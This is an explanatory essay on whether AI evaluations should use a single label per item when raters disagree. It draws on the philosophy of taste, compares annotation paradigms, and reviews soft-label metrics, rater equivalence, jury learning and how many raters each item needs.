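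The strongest evidence comes from *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), which recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models and adjusted the results to match census data. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so small differences in preference could move them several places.

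Yet Petrova and colleagues also found a clear winner. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall and ranked first among older people in both countries. In this case, a single leaderboard was a reasonable guide to which model most groups would like, but it poorly predicted which other models would suit a particular age group.

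## When is one label per item the right choice?

An evaluation loses little by keeping one label per item if each item has one right answer. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether questions of taste have one, and their answers imply different ways of labelling data.

### Can a matter of taste have a correct answer?

In the 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", reprinted in *Readings in the History of Æsthetics*, the philosopher David Hume first describes the view that every feeling is right because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. On this view, only one of a thousand conflicting opinions about a fact can be true, but two raters who honestly report opposite reactions to a comment would both be right.

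Hume thought this view went too far, because some people judge better than others. In his account, good critics have good sense, sensitivity to small differences, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice, and their joint verdict sets the standard. He illustrates this sensitivity with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one notices a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

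A rater who doesn't recognise a coded insult may sincerely call a comment harmless, but a rater who understands it is better placed to judge. But good judges can still disagree. Hume accepted that age and temperament lead people to prefer different authors without anyone being at fault. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) goes further and argues that the judges' joint verdict includes these blameless differences. A panel of ideal critics might therefore provide a range of acceptable labels for an item instead of one.

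The appeal to good judges is weakest for simple likes and dislikes. Wright (2006), in *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*, imagines disagreeing with someone about whether rhubarb is delicious, and doubts that anyone really believes in well-qualified judges of such things. Supposing that rhubarb has a hidden property of deliciousness does not help, since neither person has any reason to think their own taste detects it. The same lack of reason to trust individual taste undermines majority voting, which leads to the truth only if raters are right more often than not.

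Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), starts from the common belief that two people can disagree about taste without either being mistaken. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* gives the example of Bob, who says aubergines are tasty, and Margaret, who says they aren't. A short argument seems to show that at least one of them must be wrong:

1. Suppose that neither Bob nor Margaret is mistaken.
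2. If aubergines are tasty, Margaret is mistaken. Since she isn't, aubergines are not tasty.
3. But if aubergines are not tasty, Bob is mistaken, which contradicts the first step.

Contextualists reply that "tasty" means something like "tasty to me". Bob and Margaret are then each talking about their own taste, so both can be right. The usual objection is that this removes the disagreement. If Bob said "I'm hungry", it would be odd for Margaret to reply "No, I'm not", but "No, they aren't" is a natural reply to "Aubergines are tasty". A contextualist can answer that the two still disagree about what to cook. Zakkou's book *Faultless Disagreement* defends contextualism at length.

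On Kölbel's relativist account, Bob accepts and Margaret rejects the same claim, but it can be true from Bob's perspective and false from Margaret's. People are mistaken only if they believe something that is false from their own perspective, so the second step of the argument fails. Critics object that accepting and rejecting the same claim isn't enough for disagreement if its truth can vary. Suppose "the shop is open" is a single claim that is true at noon and false at midnight. Someone who accepts it at noon doesn't disagree with someone who rejects it at midnight.

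Relativism may also suit some judgements better than others. Baker (2014) disputes the argument that faultless disagreement supports relativism about aesthetic judgements, such as whether Mozart was a better composer than Beethoven.

Contextualism and relativism both imply that the right answer to a question of taste depends on the rater as well as the item, so developers don't have to choose between them. On either view, a dataset with only one label per item leaves out part of what makes each answer right. But developers do have to decide whether they are asking a question of taste.

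### The wording of the question

Suppose a website's rule 4 forbids insults aimed at another user. A developer could ask three questions about the comment "Anyone who voted for this is a fool."

| Question | What makes an answer right | What it means if two raters disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Do you find this offensive? | The rater's own reaction | Both may be right |
| Would most people find it offensive? | The reactions of a particular population | At least one is wrong |
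| Does it break rule 4? | The rule, as the site applies it | At least one is wrong, or the rule is unclear |

A rater could be offended by a comment, think most people wouldn't be, and judge that it doesn't address another user, all without contradicting themselves. If the form's only question is "Offensive?", the developer can't tell which of these three judgements the rater's answer reflects.

The question of what most people find offensive has one right answer, but asking raters directly may be a poor way to find it. The women who predicted other people's taste in abstract paintings held lasting beliefs about it, but those beliefs differed from one woman to another. A developer who wants to know what most people find offensive should ask a sample of them what they themselves find offensive and count the answers.

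Raters may also judge an item differently when they are applying a rule than when they are describing it. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Balagopalan and colleagues asked some people whether an outfit matched a description and others whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less likely to say that the outfit broke the code than that it had the forbidden features. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that raters consider the consequences, such as someone being punished. A developer therefore can't safely use answers to a factual question to train a system that enforces a rule.

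### Descriptive and prescriptive instructions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that developers should choose between two approaches before collecting labels. In the descriptive approach, developers invite raters to give their own views. In the prescriptive approach, they ask raters to set those views aside and apply a single standard the developers have written.

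Descriptive labels, like a detailed survey, can show which comments people disagree about. Developers can use them to model different views or to estimate how many users would accept a system's decision. But the labels don't specify how a system should behave, and developers can't tell from them alone whether a disagreement is sincere or due to error. Developers also need dozens or even hundreds of raters per item to represent a population's views well.

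Prescriptive labels can be used to train and test a system meant to follow one policy. Disagreement suggests that a rater has misapplied the instructions or that the instructions are unclear, so inter-rater agreement is a useful but imperfect measure of quality. But the labels can't show what raters think of the items, because raters were told to ignore their own opinions.

Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by randomly dividing 60 raters in the UK into three groups of 20. Each group judged the same 200 Twitter posts, on which an earlier panel of three raters had split two to one.

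| Instructions | Average agreement between two raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed criteria for hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a one-sentence definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. Raters in the first group agreed about as often as they would if every post split the 20 raters 17 to 3. Kappa was still low because one label was much more common than the other, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement.

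The third group shows that asking raters to apply criteria isn't enough to increase agreement if the criteria are brief. These raters judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, which their instructions defined only as abuse that targets a protected group or its members. They agreed with each other no more than the raters who gave their own opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters fall back on their own views when instructions are brief. This inference is reasonable because a one-sentence definition leaves each rater to decide what counts as abuse.

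The random assignment makes this good evidence that detailed instructions can produce agreement, even on posts that people had already disagreed about. But Röttger and colleagues measured only whether raters agreed. They did not measure whether raters applied the criteria as intended, and raters who misunderstood the criteria in the same way would agree just as well.

Röttger and colleagues warn that many datasets fall between the two approaches, and so neither represent a range of opinions nor apply a consistent standard. They reviewed 11 English datasets on hate speech and other abuse. Five clearly followed one of the approaches, four leaned towards one, and two fitted neither. One of those two gave raters 11 detailed criteria, but some depended on personal judgement, such as whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag.

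### The case for a single label

Moderators have to either keep or remove a comment, however divided their users are. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) therefore recommends prescriptive instructions for datasets that will be used to build moderation systems. Fleisig and colleagues are sympathetic to preserving disagreement, but they also accept that a system may have to produce one output for everyone. They cite Edenberg and Wood's argument that free societies find fair terms of cooperation even though their members continue to disagree about values.

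A written policy also makes decisions more consistent. Suppose 60% of people find a comment offensive, and a site removes it if a majority of five randomly chosen raters do. A panel will then remove the comment 68% of the time. If two users post the same comment and different panels judge them, there is a 43% chance that only one will be removed. Both users could reasonably call this unfair. Most of this inconsistency disappears if raters apply a clear rule instead.

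A policy is also easier to challenge because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, written guidelines let outsiders see which standard a dataset applies and object to it. When a standard exists only as the sum of many raters' votes, outsiders have no text to criticise. With a written policy, someone who thinks rule 4 should also protect groups of voters can argue for changing it.

A single label is also appropriate when a question is about a population. A company choosing one default layout for everybody may want to know which of two layouts most of its customers prefer. If 60% prefer the first, a random customer's own preference matches the majority's 60% of the time, so Condorcet's theorem applies here. A vote among 101 random customers will identify the majority's preference about 98% of the time. That preference is the correct answer to the company's question, but it doesn't show what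 suits the other 40%.

Finally, some dissent deserves no weight. Kraus and Kroll criticise treating every answer to a subjective question as equally valid, because all labelling data contains some noise. If ten of 100 raters click at random, about five will call a harmless comment offensive. A dataset that preserves every answer will then show a 5% minority view that nobody holds. Bad faith is harder to detect than random clicking, because raters who mark every comment by their political opponents as offensive will give the same answers in a retest. A developer can still expose them by checking their labels against a written rule.

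These arguments support making one decision per item, but they don't all support majority labels. Suppose each reader offended by a comment loses three units of wellbeing if it stays up, and every other reader loses one unit if the site removes it. If the comment offends 30 of 100 readers, the total loss is 90 units if it stays up and 70 if the site removes it. A site that wants to minimise the total loss should remove it, although the majority label is "not offensive". With these numbers, the site should remove any comment that offends more than 25% of readers. Majority voting gives the right decision for every comment only if the two losses per reader are equal.

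### When agreement comes at a cost

Detailed rules can make raters agree on labels that few people would choose for themselves. Suppose a developer defines a hateful post as one that contains any word from a list of slurs. Raters would apply this rule almost perfectly, but they would have to label a post as hateful when someone describing abuse they had suffered quoted a listed slur, and label a threat as not hateful when it used only polite words. The excellent inter-rater agreement would not reveal the problem.

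Kraus and Kroll tell a story about the UCLA television study to illustrate this danger. They blame tight definitions and the pursuit of agreement for the pairing of *America's Funniest Home Videos* with *Walker, Texas Ranger*, but the UCLA researchers' account of their method doesn't fit this explanation.

The UCLA Center for Communication Policy's *Television Violence Report* (1997) deliberately avoided a narrow definition of violence because almost everyone defines it differently. Students described each violent scene on a form, then discussed the scenes with staff at weekly meetings that often lasted more than four hours. They considered 14 questions together, including whether the violence was necessary to the story and whether it had realistic consequences, and no single factor was decisive. The students had no control over the final decisions, and only the centre's director, Jeffrey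 Cole, could declare a programme a problem.

The two programmes seem to have shared a category in the first year of the study. The Los Angeles Times' *TV Networks’ Handling of Violence Praised by Study* (1995) reports that ten of 121 prime-time series raised frequent concerns, and implies that both were among them. The study criticised *Walker* for long, graphic fights and *Home Videos* for showing painful falls without context and with funny sound effects. An executive at ABC, which broadcast *Home Videos*, replied that most Americans could understand that these were pratfalls. A year later, the Los Angeles Times (1996) listed *Walker* among the series that raised frequent concerns and *Home Videos* among those that raised only occasional ones.

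The pairing therefore seems to have come from experts using their discretion rather than from raters following strict rules. The category also meant that a programme often raised concerns, so the two could share it without being equally violent. The story is weak evidence about the harm of forcing raters to agree, but it does illustrate that a single label can hide very different reasons for assigning it, and that a panel of qualified judges can reach a verdict that much of the public would reject.

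### Who decides which views count?

Developers who keep every rater's answer still have to make choices about values. Fleisig and colleagues support the move away from single labels but argue that researchers often leave these choices unstated. Their paper presents no new data.

One choice is whose views to collect and how much weight to give each. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" to "expert-driven" labelling. All members of a community should have a say in its norms, but people with no medical training shouldn't label items that require medical knowledge. Using a majority vote is already a choice on this range, since it gives every rater equal weight.

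Fleisig and colleagues count lived experience as a form of expertise, which makes raters who have it similar to Hume's qualified judges. If four raters miss an insult aimed at a community and a fifth recognises it because they belong to that community, the fifth rater's label will be the outlier. Fleisig and colleagues point out that people often confuse two meanings of "bias" in such cases. The fifth rater is biased in the statistical sense of being far from the average, but that doesn't make them prejudiced, and the average may reflect the other raters' ignorance.

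This argument is strongest when the fifth rater knows something the others could learn. If all five understand the comment and simply react differently, it is doubtful that any of them is mistaken, as in Wright's example of people who disagree about the taste of rhubarb. A developer may still give more weight to the people the comment targets because they bear more of the harm, but that is a decision about fairness, and calling them experts doesn't settle it.

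Developers also have to decide which disagreements are acceptable. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which raters could reasonably label "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The limits are much harder to set for hate speech. If a rater sincerely and consistently finds a photograph of a mixed-race couple offensive, a survey of attitudes should record that answer, because it is true of that rater. But a developer deciding which photographs to remove doesn't have to give it any weight. A developer who leaves this decision to whichever raters happen to sign up is still making a choice, and nobody can easily challenge it.

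Preserving disagreement also makes quality control harder, because developers can no longer remove raters just for disagreeing with the others. Fleisig and colleagues suggest retests, several rounds of qualifying tasks, and control items so clear that no reasonable person would get them wrong. Control items work only if the developer is right about what is clear, so developers must still decide which disagreement is acceptable, though for fewer items.

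Collecting more views can also burden the people who provide them. Members of a small minority may have to judge a great deal of abuse aimed at them, and detailed records of their answers could compromise their privacy. Fleisig and colleagues warn that these burdens are hard to justify if the resulting system doesn't serve them better.

Personalisation, which gives each user the answer they prefer, works well when students at different levels need different explanations of the same idea. But a system that adapted to a user's false beliefs could reinforce them, so developers still have to decide which preferences to satisfy.

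Sometimes a single response can satisfy raters who seem to disagree. If one rater prefers a response because it is concise and another prefers a different response because it isn't discriminatory, a concise, non-discriminatory response could satisfy both. Developers can't see this possibility from a label that records only which response won, so they need to know why raters chose as they did.

### Conditions for using one label

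One label is defensible when something other than a rater's own reaction makes it correct. For AI responses, "Which answer gives the right date for the battle?" meets this condition, unlike "Which answer do you prefer?", because raters can check the date. "Which answer follows our policy on medical advice?" also meets it, provided that the policy is detailed enough to settle the case. If careful raters still disagree about what the policy requires, the developer should clarify it or let someone with the authority to interpret it decide, because a vote would only hide the gap in the policy.

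The question "Which answer would most of our users prefer?" also has one correct answer, unless users are evenly split. To find it, the developer needs to define the population, draw a suitable sample, and ask people for their own preferences. A smaller majority requires a larger sample. If 52% of users prefer one answer, a vote among 101 of them will identify that answer only about 66% of the time, so a developer should report such a result as too close to call.

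A single label also does little harm when nearly everyone agrees. To know that they do, the developer has to collect several independent answers, and should keep them so that others can check.

The description of the score should also match the question the raters were asked. If the labels are correct, a system that scores 95% against labels based on rule 4 applies that rule correctly 95% of the time. This doesn't show that it is 95% accurate at recognising offensive comments, because the raters weren't asked what offended them.

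## What can an evaluation score against instead of one label?

When raters report their own reactions, no single label is correct. An evaluator can instead compare a system's output with the full distribution of raters' answers, each rater's own answer, the answer of a randomly chosen rater, or the verdict of a panel whose make-up the evaluator chooses and discloses. These targets measure different things, so a system can score well against one and badly against another.

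### Scoring against the spread of answers

If six of ten raters call a comment offensive, its soft label is 60% "offensive" and 40% "not offensive". The system also predicts a share for each answer, and the evaluator measures how far the predicted shares are from the soft label.

Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares of raters who chose each answer. If raters split 60/40 on a comment, a system that predicts 100/0 is off by 0.4 on each answer, so its distance is 0.8. A system that predicts 55/45 is off by 0.05 on each, so its distance is 0.1. Both systems would score the same against a majority label because both favour the majority's answer, but the 55/45 prediction is much closer to the raters' actual split.

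Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, propose a measure that is easier to interpret. Soft accuracy adds up the overlap between the real share $P_k$ and the predicted share $Q_k$ of each answer $k$:

$$\text{soft accuracy} = \sum_k \min(P_k, Q_k)$$

The 100/0 prediction scores 0.6 + 0 = 60%, and the 55/45 prediction scores 0.55 + 0.40 = 95%. When each rater picks one answer, soft accuracy equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance, so the two measures rank systems in the same order.

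Researchers long preferred cross-entropy, $-\sum_k P_k \log Q_k$, where $P$ is the distribution of raters' labels, $Q$ is the predicted distribution, and lower is better. It ranks predictions for the same comment sensibly, but comparing its values across comments is misleading. If 60% of raters call a comment offensive, a perfect prediction scores 0.67. If all of them do, a prediction of 60% is badly wrong but scores better, at 0.51.

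Manhattan distance can reward false certainty when items have few raters. Suppose 60% of people would call each comment offensive, but only one person labels each. A system that correctly predicts 60/40 every time has an average distance of 0.96, while one that predicts 100/0 has a lower average of 0.80 and so scores better. The Brier score, which squares the gaps between predicted and observed proportions, favours the 60/40 prediction.

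Ordered scales need a different measure. Suppose everyone rates a reply 3 out of 6 for sarcasm. Predicting that everyone will say 4 and predicting that everyone will say 6 both give a Manhattan distance of 2, the maximum, because neither prediction overlaps with the real answers. Wasserstein distance instead measures how many steps, on average, the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones, which is 1 for the prediction of 4 and 3 for the prediction of 6. If four raters answer 1, 1, 2 and 3, a prediction that everyone will say 1 is off by 0, 0, 1 and 2 steps, so the distance is 0.75.

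### Predicting each rater's answer

A system can correctly predict the share of raters who hold each view and still be wrong about who holds which view. Ana found the comment "Anyone who voted for this is a fool" offensive, but Ben and Carla did not. If a system predicts that only Ben will find it offensive, its predicted shares are exactly right, with a Manhattan distance of 0, but it is wrong about both Ana and Ben. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can serve individuals, or which people's views it gets wrong, therefore has to score its predictions rater by rater.

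The Learning With Disagreements competition (LeWiDi) tested both kinds of prediction. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report results from 15 teams on four datasets. Raters judged how sarcastic a reply was, whether a social media reply was ironic, whether two questions meant the same thing, and whether one statement followed from another (the VariErr data). The organisers compared the teams' systems with random guessing and with a baseline that always gave the most common answer or spread of answers in the training data. Lower scores are better throughout the table.

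| Task | Measure | Best system | Commonest answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: sarcasm | Steps on a 6-point scale | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Spread: irony | Manhattan distance | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Spread: paraphrase | Steps on an 11-point scale | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| Spread: inference | Manhattan distance, adapted for multiple labels | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |
| Individuals: sarcasm | Average error as a share of the scale | 15.6% | 23.9% | 35.2% |
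| Individuals: irony | Wrong labels | 28.9% | 31.6% | 49.9% |
| Individuals: paraphrase | Average error as a share of the scale | 8.0% | 36.2% | 36.7% |
| Individuals: inference | Wrong labels, adapted for multiple labels | 12.4% | 34.5% | 49.7% |

The results were most discouraging on the irony dataset, where the best system predicted 71.1% of individual labels correctly, compared with 68.4% for a baseline that always gives the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. The dataset has 506 raters and nine languages, which makes it more like a real platform than the other datasets.

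The scores for predicting the spread of raters' answers about irony look poor partly because the soft labels are imprecise. Each reply had about five raters. If 60% of people would call a reply ironic, the share among five raters will differ from 60% by 17 percentage points on average. Even a system that predicted the population's exact split would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.33 on such replies. The winning score of 0.422 is closer to the best achievable result than it seems.

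The large gains on paraphrase and inference should be interpreted more cautiously. The same four people labelled every item in both datasets and explained their labels, and the leading systems used those explanations. A rater's explanation often reveals the label. If a system has the explanations for its test items, its score doesn't show how it would handle a new comment without them.

The top three teams all predicted individual raters' labels first, then combined them to get the spread. The overall winner found that examples of a rater's previous labels greatly improved predictions, while demographic details made a negligible difference. A team using a smaller model did benefit from raters' nationality and ethnicity. But every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new people, for whom Orlikowski and colleagues had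 found that demographics barely help. The four tasks also didn't cover what raters preferred or found offensive.

### Which training methods and metrics work best?

Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 ways of training a model when raters disagree, using six datasets and six metrics. The datasets covered hate speech, offensiveness, misogyny, moral sentiment, inference and legal problems. Two of the simplest methods did best. One treats each rater's answer as a separate training example, and the other trains the model to predict the soft label. Each beat training on majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric. The 78 combinations overstate the evidence, because they come from only 13 pairings of a dataset with a model, each scored on six metrics.

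Similar results from the two methods are unsurprising, because training on one vote at a time has the same average target as training on the share of votes each answer received (the soft label). The difference may matter more when votes are scarce. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers on 5 to 50 votes per picture. In all 12 comparisons, training on one vote at a time predicted the full spread of human answers better than training on the soft label, though the gains were small. With the full set of votes, the two methods performed equally well.

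Kurniawan and colleagues also tested the metrics against expert opinion. In their legal dataset, lawyers had marked which of 33 areas of law applied to each problem described by a person seeking help. Eighteen lawyers then chose the more accurate of two outputs from models trained in different ways. The researchers used about 1,200 of these choices to rank the training methods, then checked which metrics gave similar rankings.

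For the smaller model, soft micro F1, a version of soft accuracy for items with several labels, had a correlation of 0.80 with the lawyers' ranking. Ordinary micro F1, which ignores disagreement, did about as well, at 0.79. For the larger model, the correlation was 0.34 for soft micro F1 and almost zero for ordinary micro F1, but no metric's correlation was statistically significant. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend soft micro F1 as one of the best metrics. Their results support it as a reasonable choice, but the comparison involves only 13 training methods on one dataset.

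Relying on Jensen-Shannon divergence alone is risky because this common measure of the difference between two distributions can make poor predictions look excellent. If raters split 50/50 and a system predicts 20/80, soft accuracy is 70%, but the score based on Jensen-Shannon divergence is 93%. On the legal data, the smaller model trained on majority labels scored 98.5% by this measure and 64.5% by soft micro F1. The Jensen-Shannon score is so high because most areas of law are irrelevant to any given problem, and the model gets credit for each one it correctly leaves out.

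Entropy correlation measures how well a system predicts which items people disagree on. Entropy is highest when answers are evenly split and zero when everyone agrees. This measure could help a developer decide which comments to send to human moderators, but it doesn't show whether the system correctly predicts what people think. For example, a system that predicts a 40/60 split for every comment with a 60/40 split gets the entropy exactly right but the majority wrong.

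### One rater at a time

An evaluation can take disagreement into account even if the system gives only yes/no answers. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend scoring those answers against one rater's labels, repeating this for the other raters, and averaging the scores. If a system calls a comment offensive and 60% of raters agree, it gets 0.6 of a point. The average estimates how often the system would agree with a randomly chosen person.

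Scoring a system against a majority vote distorts the estimate of how many people agree with it. If 60% of people find each comment offensive, a system that always answers "offensive" agrees with 60% of people, but on average it scores 65% against the majority of three raters and 68% against the majority of five.

Resnick and colleagues recommend their method of scoring against individual raters if items have no objectively correct answer, or if a mistake on an obvious item does more harm than a mistake on a borderline one. For example, a missed tumour harms the patient equally whether it was easy or hard to see, but a hospital may face greater liability for missing one that 90% of radiologists would have caught. If there is a correct answer and all mistakes matter equally, the evaluator should find that answer by other means, such as a biopsy. They prove that no fixed number of raters can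 reliably substitute for the correct answer.

A score of 60% is hard to judge without knowing how well people would do. Resnick and colleagues therefore define a system's rater equivalence as the number of people whose combined answers predict another person's answer as well as the system does. To calculate it, the evaluator sets aside one rater's answer to each item, combines the answers of other raters in panels of one, two or more, and scores each panel against the answer set aside. The evaluator then compares the system's score with the panels' scores.

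Suppose every comment in a test splits people 60 to 40, but which answer has the majority varies by comment. One person's answer matches another's 52% of the time. The majority answer of three people matches another person's 53% of the time, and that of five people 54%. A system that matches a random person 53% of the time therefore predicts that person's answer about as well as three raters do. A system that always gives the true majority label reaches 60%, which is higher than a panel of any fixed size can reach.

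In practice, Resnick and colleagues prefer a better way of combining answers than a simple majority. Their method looks at how often a particular pattern of answers is followed by another "yes" elsewhere in the dataset. They applied it to three published cases:

- **Personal attacks on Wikipedia:** a classifier from Jigsaw was worth 7.63 raters after they adjusted its probabilities to match how often raters said "yes", and 4.24 before. Its developers had placed it between three and five raters, using the majority of ten people as the truth.
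- **Credibility of news events:** a classifier based on the language of tweets was worth 0.48 raters. Asking one person about just under half of the events would have been as informative. After adjustment, its predictions ranged only from 78% to 83%, when raters called events "certainly accurate" 80% of the time overall.
- **Popular images on Reddit:** knowing which of two images had more net upvotes was worth 2.39 raters for predicting which one a person would prefer, although most images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

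The Reddit figure probably understates how well the votes predict preferences. The calculation uses only which image had more votes, not how many more, and the researchers who collected the data had found that votes predicted preferences reliably when the gap was large. The Jigsaw estimate is also uncertain. Adding a rater to a panel of seven or eight barely improves the panel's score, so a small change in the classifier's score could greatly change its rater equivalence.

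Rater equivalence measures how well a system predicts people's answers, so a value of eight doesn't mean that the system judges offensiveness better than a person. An overall figure can also hide the fact that a system predicts one group's answers well and another's badly. Resnick and colleagues suggest calculating rater equivalence separately for each group.

### Choosing the panel openly

A random rater represents whoever happened to do the labelling. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose views count. The developer specifies a jury by giving seats to people with particular characteristics. A model trained on every rater's labels then fills the seats with raters from the dataset and predicts how each would judge a new comment. It repeats this with many randomly drawn juries, averages the predictions within each jury, and reports the median of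 those averages.

The makeup of a jury can change its verdict. In the DICES conversation about a "lynching tree", 70% of Black raters and 36% of white raters judged the chatbot's reply unsafe. On a jury of three Black and nine white raters, an average of 44.5% would call it unsafe. With six of each, the average would be 53%.

However, the jurors are predictions, and models learn the habits of particular raters more easily than the views of a group. A simulated jury may therefore represent the few group members who labelled the training data rather than the whole group. An evaluator who can afford to recruit the chosen panel can avoid this by asking real people.

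### Does the right distribution lead to the right decision?

To decide whether to remove a comment, a moderator needs a rule as well as a prediction of how many people will find it offensive. The more accurate prediction can still lead to the wrong decision under that rule. Suppose a site removes comments that offend more than 25% of readers, and a comment offends 30%. System X predicts 20% and System Y predicts 45%. X is closer to the truth, with a Manhattan distance of 0.2 against 0.3, but its prediction is below the threshold, so the site would wrongly keep the comment. With Y's prediction, the site would correctly remove it.

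Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, make a similar objection to soft metrics, which they say test whether a model's probabilities match people's answers and not whether its decisions are good. They keep the majority label but give each mistake a cost based on how clearly raters voted:

$$\text{cost} = \left|\log \frac{n_{\text{yes}} + 1}{n_{\text{no}} + 1}\right|$$

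With ten raters, the penalty for a mistake is 0.34 on a comment that splits them 6 to 4 and 2.40 on one they all label the same way, about seven times as much. The final score is the system's total penalty divided by the penalty for getting every comment wrong.

This measure separates the three imaginary systems from the earlier comparison of majority labels. Half of the 100 comments split people 95 to 5, and half split them 55 to 45. With 100 raters per comment, the results are:

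| System | Comments given the minority's label | Ordinary error | Cost-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 that split 95 to 5 | 10% | 19% |
| B | 10 that split 55 to 45 | 10% | 1% |
| C | 30 that split 55 to 45 | 30% | 4% |

Kang and Mussmann also tried a simpler weight for each error, the gap between the two sides' shares of the vote. When every item has the same number of raters, the weighted error measures how far a system falls short of the highest possible agreement with a random person. It is therefore the same score that Resnick and colleagues recommend, on a different scale.

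On a large set of online comments, one toxicity classifier had an ordinary error of 5.3% but a cost-weighted error of 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on comments that had divided raters. A third version of the cost formula gave 0.9%. Across the datasets, cost-weighted error ranked models almost exactly as ordinary error did, with rank correlations of about 0.95 to 0.98, so the weighting seldom changed which model came out ahead. Giving more weight in training to examples with higher error costs didn't consistently improve the models.

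The formula assumes that mistakes matter less when people disagree, which isn't always true. In the earlier example, an offensive comment harmed each offended reader three times as much as its removal harmed anyone else, so a site should remove a comment that offends 30 of 100 readers. The vote-based formula would count that removal as a fairly serious mistake. Kang and Mussmann accept that when harms are known, they should replace penalties based on votes. They also warn that an item may look ambiguous because few raters belong to the group it affects, so developers could use low penalties to excuse poor performance on such items.

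Soft labels are still useful for decisions, because developers can apply different rules to the same prediction. If a system accurately predicts the share of readers a comment will offend, one site could use it to remove comments that offend at least 25% of readers, and another could set the threshold at 50%. An evaluator should score both the system's predictions and the decisions that follow from them.

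### Soft labels keep the noise too

A soft label records every answer, including slips and guesses. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, correcting for raters who contradicted themselves changed a typical 60/40 split to about 65/35. If an evaluator uses the uncorrected soft label, a system that predicts people's settled views (65/35) has a distance of 0.1 from it, while a system that reproduces their slips (60/40) gets a perfect score.

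Scoring against one rater at a time has the same problem, as Resnick and colleagues acknowledge, but the problem may not change which system scores higher. Suppose raters give the opposite of their real view 10% of the time on every item. A system that agrees with 74% of people's real views will then score 69%, and one that agrees with 66% will score 63%. The gap shrinks but the order stays the same. The order can change if raters make this error more often on some items than on others.

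### How many raters does each item need?

Most datasets have three to five raters per item, which is too few to describe a divided population. The table shows what happens when the true split on a comment is 60/40.

| Raters | Chance of the wrong majority | Average error in the measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 17 points |
| 11 | 25% | 12 points |
| 21 | 17% | 9 points |
| 101 | 2% | 4 points |

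But evaluators usually have a fixed budget, so more raters per item means fewer items. The best balance depends on what they want to measure. For a score against one rater at a time, with $N$ items, $K$ raters per item and a different person giving each label, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{V_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{rater}}}{NK}$$

Here $V_{\text{item}}$ is how much the system's agreement with people varies between items, and $V_{\text{rater}}$ is how much individual raters vary on the same item. The total number of labels is $NK$, so with a fixed budget the second term is constant and only adding items reduces the first. Labelling 2,000 comments with one rater each therefore gives a more precise average than labelling 100 comments with 20 raters each, but one label per comment can't show how opinion on that comment divides.

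Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology reached a different conclusion for measures that use the spread of answers. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common metrics. The next study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), compared adding raters with adding items. According to the summary in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), adding raters made comparisons more reliable than adding items did in tests on five datasets, and 1,000 labels or fewer could be enough with more than ten raters per item.

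The 2026 study also allowed for raters' habits. It simulated two systems from real human answers. System A answered as the raters did, and System B did too, but with 30% of its responses replaced by random answers. The researchers then looked for the smallest total number of labels that would reliably show A to be better, and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result with that total.

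| Data | Scored against | Labels | Raters per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES conversations | Majority label | 5,000 | 40 | 125 |
| DICES conversations | Spread of answers | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Social media comments | Majority label | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Social media comments | Spread of answers | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

Scoring against the spread of answers took fewer labels in both cases, and the advantage grew when the systems were more alike. With 20% random answers on the DICES data, 2,500 labels were enough to detect the difference using the spread, while even 50,000 were not enough using accuracy against majority labels.

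Any ten conversations would expose System B's random answers, because the randomness affected every conversation equally. A real system might fail only on sarcasm or in one dialect, and a ten-item test could easily miss that, so evaluators shouldn't conclude that ten conversations make a good test. The comments dataset also had few raters per item, so the simulated panels of 20 contained the same people several times.

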